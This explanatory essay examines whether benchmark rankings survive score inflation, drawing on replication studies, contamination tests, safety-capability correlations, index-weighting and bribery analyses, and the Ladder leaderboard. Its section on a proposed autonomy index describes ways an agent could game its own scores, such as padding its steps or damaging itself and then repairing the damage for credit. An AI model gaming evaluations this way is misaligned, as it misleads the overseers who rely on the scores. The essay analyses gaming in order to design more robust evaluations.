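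## Do higher-ranked systems still turn out to be better?

Memorised answers, heavy practice and outright cheating all raise scores, but a ranking can be right even when every score in it is too high. Arguments about gaming often mix up these two problems. For two systems, A and B,

score gap = (true level of A − true level of B) + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

If gaming raises every system's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. A weaker system ranks above a stronger one only when gaming adds more points to its score than to the stronger system's, and that difference exceeds the real gap in quality. For example, if A is four points better than B but gaming adds five more points to B's score than to A's, B ranks higher. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a second test that developers couldn't prepare for.

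### New photographs for old benchmarks

The first large studies of this kind date from 2019, before chatbots. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedures that had produced those images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested models from that whole period on the new images.

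Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, counting one guess per image.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
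| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The old and new accuracies lie close to a straight line. On ImageNet,

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that was 10 points better on the original images was therefore about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the same lead grew to about 17 points. If later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old images, those gains would have shrunk on new ones. Tuning could still have raised every model's score by the same amount, but that wouldn't affect the order.

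### Why accuracy fell but the order held

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop: chance, tuning on the old images, and a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Chance was too small to explain it, since it would typically shift a score on 10,000 images by no more than a point. The straight line was evidence against tuning. The remaining explanation was a difference in difficulty, even though they had copied the original procedure as closely as they could.

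They could test this because they had recorded how many workers agreed that each image matched its label. From the same pool, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' acceptance rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images that at least 70% accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
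| The most widely accepted images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the tested networks that came after AlexNet. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on how the images are selected, which also makes it hard to interpret claims that a program beats people at recognising images.

A simple formula shows how the order can survive such a change. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds an image's difficulty, then

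accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ is another S-shaped curve, like the one in Epoch AI's index. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 2 and 1 score 92% and 76%. If μ, the average difficulty, rises to 0.5, they score 86% and 64%, so the better model's lead grows from 16 points to 22. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The ranking stays the same here because harder images lower every model's score, whereas gaming helps some models more than others.

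### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests randomly split the test set into a public part and a private part, so the two should be about equally difficult. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had been fitting their systems to the public items, public scores would have been higher than private ones.

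Public scores mostly weren't inflated. In all but five of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, public and private scores differed on average by less than about two points, in either direction. The five exceptions had other faults. One had a split that wasn't properly random, and another had a public test set of only 90 items. A third had about 4,000 items, but they all came from brain recordings of seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions to the most popular contests, any inflation was about one point at most. This suggests that attacks like the random-guessing one Blum and Hardt demonstrated were rare. For contests like these, Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 items.

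The Kaggle study did not analyze changes in rank, because near-ties change places by chance. On 10,000 private items, chance shifts a score of 80% by about 0.4 points, so dozens of entries within that range could swap places even if nobody had gamed anything. The study is therefore strong evidence that inflation was small, but only indirect evidence about the order. Inflation that small could still change the order of entries with close scores, but it can't overturn a large lead.

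### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

Neither study involved language models, whose training data may contain the test itself. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the set of school math word problems. The data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check its 1,205 problems without help from a language model.

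Scores could be lower on the new problems because those problems were harder, so the researchers tested people on both sets. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
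|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.2 |

The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones, while some smaller models lost up to eight points. This time, inflation did affect the order. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, went from 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to 7 points behind it, and fell from 12th to 20th among the 63 models. But GPT-4o came first on both tests, and nine of the top ten models on the old problems stayed in the top ten on the new ones. Even the models with the most inflated scores could solve many of the new problems, and Phi-2 solved half of them.

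Memorisation explains only part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old test, a sign that they might have been trained on it, tended to lose more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems even if it never included the problems themselves.

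The strongest models may have kept their scores because they could solve the problems anyway, so memorising the answers would have helped them little. Or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

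### What happens when every model gets the same practice?

New questions expose memorised answers, but they don't remove the advantage of having practised that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this advantage in 56 base models, language models that haven't yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data.

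With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little.

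| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows show a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave some older models extra practice, which produced gaps much like the real ones. They then removed that advantage by giving every model the same practice.

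Another experiment suggests that the advantage came from familiarity with the format rather than memorised answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

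Practice also changed how model families appeared to rank. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, but afterwards none of the three stood out.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating, and it can be useful. Someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, and won't train it further, is better off with one already trained for that task. But it is a mistake to read the 7-point lead as a lead in knowledge, which is what MMLU is supposed to test.

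### Do rankings then agree with each other?

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make rankings from different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 versions, and ranked the models before and after. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

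τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Giving the models equal practice raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88% on average, so disagreements roughly halved. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

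The shared training might have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and a research archive, all from 2025, after the models' release. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before the shared training had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it, which suggests that the training revealed differences that were already there. For models that already had chatbot training, the average was only 0.51.

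The high agreement probably overstates how well the method would choose between nearly equal models, such as two leading systems. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. The method also ranks models by what they could do after training on a task, which is the right comparison only for a company that plans to adapt a model.

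### Are rankings the reliable product?

Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks produce reliable rankings rather than reliable scores. The evidence for this is good for the image benchmarks. Models' scores depended on which photographs the organisers chose, but their ranking carried over to new photographs and, in the ImageNot study, to a different dataset. ImageNet entrants also all trained on the same photographs, so none had an advantage from better training data.

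Companies choose their own training data for language models. In the train-before-test study, the raw rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs, so for these models the thesis holds much better after equal practice than before it. Outsiders often can't give the leading commercial systems equal practice because, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge, some companies don't make it easy for others to train their models. Many newer benchmarks also come without practice material. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), removes this second obstacle by using reinforcement learning at the time of the test instead, which also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings into closer agreement. But outsiders would still need to be able to train the model.

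Leaderboard readers can't adjust scores for the advantage a model gets from having trained on test data. According to a 2025 position paper, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, most developers don't publish how much of a test was in the training data, and outsiders can't measure it directly without access to that data.

Even among such systems, one with a large lead is probably still better, because inflation would have to differ by more than the lead to reverse the order. How large the lead must be depends on the test. Between GSM8K and GSM1k, the changes in models' scores ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4, so a lead of a few points between two arbitrary models meant little. The leading models' scores changed by only a point or two, about what chance would produce. If today's leading developers all practise so heavily that more practice hardly helps,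 their scores may be inflated by similar amounts and the ranking may be correct. But nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and the discovery of memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified is a reason not to assume it.

### Checking a ranking against real work

A new test can share the faults of the old one, so a better check would be to give the models real work and have people grade the results. But grading whole projects by hand is slow, and a small number of tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty. For example, if one model beats another by an average of 17 points but the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, a few tasks may not be enough to show which model is better.

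| Number of tasks | 95% interval for the true average gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | −8 to 42 points |
| 10 | 3 to 31 points |
| 20 | 8 to 26 points |

The model that did worse on five tasks could still be the better one, but that would be very unlikely with 20 tasks. Even 1,000 tasks from one company would only show how well the models do that company's kind of work, as judged by its graders. A law firm or a hospital could rank the models differently.

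### When a safety ranking is really a capability ranking

A ranking can also hold up on every new test and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in benchmarks meant to measure AI safety. They worried that a company could train a larger model, see its safety score rise and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

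They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their rankings by capability score and by the amount of computing used to train them.

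For alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want, they used two familiar measures:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By this measure, the two alignment benchmarks correlated with capability tests about as strongly as those tests did with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could climb either ranking without making a model safer. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would have this problem, so they recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

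The choice of benchmarks makes this result less surprising. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers. Neither benchmark was likely to detect, say, a model's willingness to deceive its user. Ren and colleagues included them because alignment benchmarks often measure helpfulness. They also report high correlations for many other safety benchmarks.

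A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, in which case the higher-ranked system is safer in that respect. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The figures are also rough. If all 26 chat models in the study had Arena scores, the 95% interval for the 62.1% would run from about 30% to 80%. The models ranged from a Qwen with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Across such a range, differences in capability largely determine scores on almost any measure. But the same benchmark could rank a few leading models of similar capability mainly by something else, such as safety, style or chance.

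## Is an index harder to game than a leaderboard?

An index combines scores from many tests, so a trick that works on one test adds only a fraction of what it would add on a leaderboard for that test alone. This protection is weaker than the weights suggest, because averaging also shrinks the genuine differences between models. It doesn't help against tricks that work on several tests at once, and its strength depends on the formula used to combine the scores.

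### What a single component is worth

In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index,

gain on the index = weight × gain on the component

A model that gains 20 percentage points on a component weighted 15% gains 3 points on the index. At a weight of 10% it gains 2, and at 5% it gains 1.

Whether three points matter depends on how far apart the models are. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first, at 65. GPT-6.2 Astra is at about 62, because Artificial Analysis placed it five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had 57. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Neon at 61, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

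| Model | Index | Gain needed on one 15% component to catch the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 20 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 27 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 33 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 40 points |

First place is currently fairly safe. Gaining 20 percentage points on FrontierCode, the test of changes to real software, means solving about 26 more of its 132 tasks. The lower places are much closer together. The same three index points would lift Claude Opus 5.5 past both Gemini models and level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gaining one point, enough to close the gap between Carbon and Neon, requires solving only five more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

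The top of the table has been just as close. Carbon took first place by 59 to 58 the day after version 5 came out (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Its rating on AA-Briefcase, the test of office projects, was 126 points higher than that of Google's previous model. The index's formula converts that improvement to 0.9 index points, about the size of Carbon's lead. The largest part of the improvement was in presentation, which language models judge. There is no sign that Google gamed this, and clients do care how a report looks. But a developer could try to gain a point by tailoring presentation to what the judging models score highly.

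### Averaging also shrinks the gaps

The launch scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the index is harder to game than a component with a 15% weight, but by much less than the factor of almost seven that the weight seems to imply. Claude Opus 5.5 led by four points on FrontierCode but by only one point on the index, partly because Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra stronger on Terminal-Bench-Science.

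GPT-6 Astra needed four more percentage points to catch up on a FrontierCode leaderboard, and 6.7 to catch up on the index through FrontierCode alone. The index was therefore only about 1.7 times harder to game in this case, though the figure is rough because the published totals are rounded. This can happen with other indices too, because models that are good at different things end up with similar averages, and a small increase in one score can then change their order.

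The gain from gaming an index also depends on which component is gamed. The largest component without private questions or held-out answers is Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% at launch. If Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised every solution, it would gain the other 41 points, which would add 6.2 points to its index score, enough to draw level with Claude Fable 5.2.

Dilution also depends on each trick working on only one test. FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests all require an agent to work with code and command-line tools, and together they make up 40% of the index. If heavy practice on that format raised all three scores by 7.5 points, the index would rise by three points.

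### Training on a test as bribing a voter

Zhang and Hardt compared tasks to voters to study unstable rankings, and the same comparison can be used to measure how hard a benchmark is to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer who trains a model on a test task as someone who bribes a voter. The bribed voter moves the briber's candidate up the ballot and leaves the other candidates in the same order. Similarly, training raises the model's score on that task without changing other models' scores.

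Researchers who study elections call this shift bribery. In the version used here, each voter has a fixed price, and a briber who pays it can move the candidate to the top of that voter's ranking. The developer has to find a set of tasks that it can train on within its budget and that is large enough to put the model first overall.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard under the mean win rate, provided that no models tie on a task, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible sets of tasks, and with 57 there are more than 10¹⁷.

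The result gives little protection in practice, because it concerns the hardest possible cases and real benchmarks are small enough for ordinary optimisation software to solve exactly. All the calculations in the study, including the statistical tests, took about two hours on a laptop. When the aim is to use as few tasks as possible, a fast method also finds a set no larger than 1.5 times the minimum plus one, so if four tasks would do, it finds at most seven. The calculation requires the rivals' scores, which an attacker can get from a public leaderboard.

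More importantly, the theorem is about finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort. A developer willing to waste some effort can train on all the tasks.

### Why the formula matters

A better measure of protection is the minimum number of tasks a developer has to train on to reach first place. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and ten models. The leader scores 80% on every task. A weaker model, T, scores 40% on one task, 50% on another and 76% on the other eight. The remaining eight models score between 76% and 80% on every task. As in the study, training on a task raises T's score on that task to 100% and doesn't change its other scores.

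| Rule for ranking the models | What T needs to draw level or lead | Tasks to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | An average of at least 80% | 2 |
| Median score | At least 80% on half of the tasks | 5 |
| Pairwise majority | To match or beat each rival on half of the tasks | 5 |
| Mean win rate | As many wins in total as the leader | 9 |

The arithmetic mean is easy to game because a large gain on one task makes up for small deficits on many others. Training T on its two worst tasks adds 110 percentage points to its total and raises its average from 69.8% to 80.8%, although T still scores below every rival on the other eight tasks.

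Under this rule, the best strategy is simple. The developer starts with the tasks that have the most room for improvement and stops as soon as

sum of the gains ≥ number of tasks × gap in average score

Under the mean win rate, scoring 100% on a task counts the same as narrowly beating the best rival, so a big gain on one task can't make up for losses on others. T starts with no wins and the leader with 90. Each task T trains on gives it nine wins and takes one from the leader, so they are tied at 81 after nine tasks.

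### The numbers on two real benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues applied this measure to published scores on two sets of tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. The BIG-Bench Hard scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks. The MMLU scores come from HELM and cover 22 models on 57 subjects. For each model, the researchers calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The table shows the median number across models, where the "top quarter" is the quarter of models with the highest average scores.

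| Ranking rule | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 of 24 | 18 | 44.5 of 57 | 21 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 9 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Median score | 12 | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 12 | 29 | 18 |

The mean win rate was the hardest rule to game on both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. A typical model needed 92% of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and 78% of the MMLU subjects to game it, compared with 54% and 28% for the arithmetic mean.

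Most of the models started far behind the leader, so the figures for all models overstate how hard gaming would be for the developers most likely to try it. Under the arithmetic mean, a typical model in the top quarter on MMLU needed to game only six or seven subjects, about 11% of the total, while the mean win rate still required 21. These figures are rough because the top quarter on MMLU is only six models, but the larger benchmark shows the same pattern.

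The study also counted the models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer. On MMLU, there were three under the arithmetic mean and one under the mean win rate. Both counts include the model already in first place, so under the mean win rate no other model could have taken the lead this way.

Choosing tasks cleverly also helps less under the mean win rate. On MMLU, compared with what average-sized gains would require, picking the best subjects typically reduced the number needed by 43% under the arithmetic mean and by about 10% under the mean win rate.

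### The hardest rule to bribe has another weakness

In the example with ten tasks, much of the protection under the mean win rate came from the eight models packed between T and the leader. Without them, T would tie with the leader after five tasks instead of nine. The protection therefore depends on which other models are in the ranking.

Ranking models by wins also gives developers another way to reach first place, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others, as Zhang and Hardt showed. A developer allowed to enter several models could look for an extra entry that takes more wins from a rival than from the developer's best model. Training on the test is harder under this rule, but gaming the ranking with extra models could be easier than under the arithmetic mean, where a new entry can't change the order of the existing ones.

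HELM's organisers first used the mean win rate because their tests had different scales, which makes averages hard to interpret. For HELM Capabilities, a new set of tests in 2025, they switched to the average score, partly because win rates depended on which models they compared. They also found that small changes in scores could affect win rates too much. Under pairwise majority, adding models can't change how an existing pair compares. The results can form a cycle, but on both benchmarks in the study one model beat every other, so there was no cycle at the top.

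Most indices are averages, so a leaderboard based on wins across many tests can be harder to game by training on test data than an index made from the same tests.

### How much does the number of tasks matter?

The study's assumptions mostly favour the developer. A model trained on leaked questions may still fall short of a perfect score, and the training can make it worse at other tasks. But training on one task may improve the model's results on similar ones, so the developer might need to train it on fewer tasks than the study suggests.

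The number of tasks is also an imperfect measure of how hard an index is to game. When Gordienko and colleagues counted test questions instead, the typical model on MMLU needed 2,307 questions under the arithmetic mean and 8,446 under the mean win rate. The difference matters little to a company that trains on a large share of the web. All 57 MMLU subjects are in one public dataset, so a developer who has copied some of them can easily copy the rest. Requiring more tasks may still make gaming easier to detect, because an auditor has more contaminated material to find.

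For a composite index, the number of components is a more realistic obstacle to gaming. The tests in the Intelligence Index come from several publishers, in different formats, and many are private, so preparing for five of them takes more work than copying five parts of the same file. The study didn't examine such an index, though, and its results for 24 or 57 equally weighted tasks don't carry over directly to nine tests with unequal weights.

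### One program in ten

SPEC's processor benchmarks show how much one component can do. The first suite, from 1989, had ten programs, and the score was the geometric mean of the ten speed-ups:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

One program, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 tables of numbers. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine. Around 1990, compiler writers found a way to reorganise the multiplication in that line so that the processor could reuse numbers it had already fetched from memory. On one IBM workstation, matrix300 ran more than nine times as fast with a new compiler as it had with an earlier one.

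A ninefold gain on one program would have raised the overall score, a geometric mean, by a factor of 9^(1/10), or about 25%, if the other nine programs had stayed the same. An arithmetic mean would have risen by 80% if all ten ratios had been equal beforehand.

The new compilers used a legitimate technique that is also useful for other programs that work with large tables, and engineers still use it. But a buyer whose own programs did something else would have seen no such improvement. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992.

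The episode also shows why it matters whether a component has a ceiling. A test score can't rise above 100%, so a component weighted 15% can add at most 15 points to the Intelligence Index. A speed ratio has no such limit, so one program can keep raising the total as long as engineers can make it faster.

The problem came back three decades later in a more blatant form. In February 2024, SPEC disqualified more than 2,600 published results for computers with Intel processors. Intel's compiler had included an optimisation aimed at one program in the SPEC CPU 2017 suite, xalancbmk, which converts documents between formats. SPEC ruled that the optimisation relied on advance knowledge of the program and its data and would be of little use elsewhere.

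That suite's main integer scores again combine ten programs with a geometric mean, so making one program 50% faster would raise the score by only about 4%. This dilution reduced the gain from the trick, but a small gain can still be worth having when competing machines are close together, and one change to a compiler can improve the results of every manufacturer that uses it.

An index's own publisher can also game it. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy they made it to run a company. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had altered China's data in three areas for the 2018 edition, which moved the country from 85th to 78th. The Bank discontinued the index in 2021. The index's many components gave little protection here, because staff could change several of them.

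### A score that nobody has optimised yet

Most gaming is discovered only after people have had a reason to raise a score. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes an index, the AAI-Index, that can be examined before anyone has such a reason. It is meant to measure how well an AI system can work by itself, and it combines ten scores between 0 and 1 for abilities such as planning, memory, tool use, coordination with other agents and self-improvement. Chojecki describes the tests but hasn't built them, and the paper contains no results for real systems.

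The index is a weighted geometric mean:

AAI-Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. Chojecki chose this formula to penalise lopsided systems. He also suggests optionally multiplying the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score.

Suppose an index combines four equally weighted scores, and a system gets 0.9 on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth.

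| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Raise the 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Raise one 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Under the geometric mean, a small gain on a test where the system scores 0.3 raises the index three times as much as the same gain on a test where it scores 0.9. This gives developers a good reason to work on weaknesses they might otherwise ignore, but also to game the weakest test first, since a trick raises the index as much as a real improvement does. With the optional adjustment, raising the weakest score to 0.5 adds 0.18 to the index instead of 0.09, which strengthens both incentives.

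The incentive is strongest near zero, because one zero makes the index zero. Suppose ten scores have equal weights, nine of them are 0.9 and the last is 0. Raising the last score to 0.01 lifts the index from 0 to 0.57. A lucky success or a small marking error could produce most of that increase.

Chojecki's own illustration, which uses invented scores, doesn't follow this rule. One system with two zeros has an index of 0.13, and another with one zero has 0.40, but the published formula would give both of them 0. Replacing zero scores with a small minimum value keeps the index above 0, but the choice of minimum then affects the result. With ten equal weights, using 0.01 instead of 0.001 for one score would raise the index by 26%.

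With the geometric mean, a developer has most reason to game the test on which its system scores lowest, so someone defending the index knows which test to check most closely for that system. But different systems have different weaknesses, and any of the ten tests could be the lowest score for some developer, so all ten have to be robust.

### Would the safeguards work?

Chojecki proposes more safeguards against gaming than many published benchmarks have. Programs would generate the tasks from random seeds, which the organisers would keep secret until after the test. Websites and tools would change during testing in ways that developers couldn't predict. Agents would have to record all their actions, and auditors would check at random for hidden human help. Other researchers would recalculate the results.

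Together, these measures would make it much harder to memorise answers or have a person secretly do the work. They would be less effective against a developer who follows every rule but exploits how a score is defined. Three of the ten definitions could be exploited this way.

The autonomy score depends on how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a limit. If the limit is 100 actions, an agent that finishes a job in 10 gets a raw score of 0.1, while one that takes 100 gets 1. Chojecki introduced the limit to stop extremely long runs from inflating the score, but an agent can still gain by adding pointless steps until it reaches the limit. He recommends publishing the share of tasks agents complete without help, which would give readers a way to spot this padding, but the formula doesn't include it.

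The coordination score compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same tasks:

coordination = (team's score − single agent's score) / (1 − single agent's score)

If the team scores 0.9 and the single agent 0.8, the result is 0.5. A developer could raise the result to 0.83 without improving the team by making the single agent score only 0.4. Chojecki's safeguard is to give both the same tasks and budget. This prevents the team from winning simply by using more resources, but it doesn't ensure that the single agent performs as well as it can.

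The self-revision score, which has the largest weight, adds up the improvements an agent makes to itself and treats each loss as zero. An agent could therefore damage itself slightly, repair the damage and get credit for the repair. In Chojecki's example, an improvement of 0.04, made with little human help, adds 0.36 to the raw score after scaling. Three such repairs would reach the maximum, although the agent would be no better than when it started.

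One of the main safeguards wouldn't catch this. It requires testers to undo a change and check that the improvement disappears, and it would disappear, because undoing the repair brings back the fault. An auditor who read the records could notice the pattern, but subtracting losses from gains would be simpler.

Evaluators also have a lot of influence, because they choose the lower and upper reference points used to rescale each raw score. Any score at or below the lower point becomes zero. Chojecki requires evaluators to publish these points and keep them fixed for a set period, which stops them from moving the points after seeing the results but not from choosing favourable ones at the start.

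Evaluators can also leave out a test. The score for controlling a robot is optional, and it has no weight in the version for software agents. This is reasonable for a program that only works on a computer, but in the example with four scores, dropping the robot score of 0.3 would raise the index from 0.68 to 0.90, a larger gain than either improvement in the table. Chojecki recommends publishing results with and without the robot score, so that readers can see how much of a system's index comes from leaving it out.

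## What makes a score harder to game, and what does it cost?

Chojecki's safeguards are only proposals, but organisers of working leaderboards and indices already use similar ones. Each defence stops only some kinds of gaming, and most have drawbacks. For example, a secret test is harder to memorise but also harder for outsiders to check.

### Telling entrants less

Every score an organiser returns reveals a little about the hidden answers, so people could climb Kaggle's public leaderboard using random guesses. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but that rounding was far too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to withhold most of this feedback while letting people submit as often as they like.

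The organiser first chooses a margin, η, and then does the following for each team:

1. Start without a published error rate.
2. When the team submits an entry, work out its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the team's published rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
4. Otherwise, show the old rate again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's published error rate is 20%. Entries with error rates of 19.4% and 25% both get the reply "20%", so the team can't tell a slight improvement from a failure. An entry with an error rate of 18.7% gets "19%". Each new published rate is at least a point below the last, so the rate can change only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits.

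Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the largest gap, at any time in the contest, between the published rate and the true error rate of the best entry so far. With k submissions and n test items, this gap is very likely to stay below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under ordinary scoring, leaderboard error can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, going from 1,000 to 4,000 submissions doubles √(k/n) but raises the Ladder's bound on the error by only about 3%. However, halving that bound takes roughly eight times as many items.

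A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best item by item and publishes the result if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. If only one of the two is right on 10% of 4,000 items, the new entry has to improve by more than 0.5 points, but if they differ on only 2%, the threshold is 0.2 points. Blum and Hardt adapted the guessing attack to exploit this version, and the published score was still off by no more than chance would explain. Honest competitors would have lost very little under it. When Blum and Hardt replayed the 1,785 real Kaggle submissions through it, only two of the top ten changed places in the private ranking and three in the public one.

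The Ladder is much weaker against a team with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* estimates that thirty accounts, the number Baidu's team had, would require about thirty times as much test data. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which is more conservative but works even if people use multiple accounts to cheat.

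No version of the Ladder helps if a model learned the answers before its first submission. Organisers also can't use it when developers run the test themselves, as they often do with language models.

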